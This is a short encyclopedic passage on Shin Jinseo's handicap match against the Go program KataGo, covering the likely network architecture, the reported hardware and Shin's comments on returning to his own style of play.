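The network Shin played was probably convolutional, since KataGo's first official version with transformers appeared eight days after the match. According to *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分* (DoNews), it ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, though this comes from an automatically generated summary. Shin told 이데일리 (*AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서*, 2026) that he had gone back to his own style of play instead of imitating AI, and that next time he would like to try from a less favourable position. In a later match he would also face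 a stronger network.
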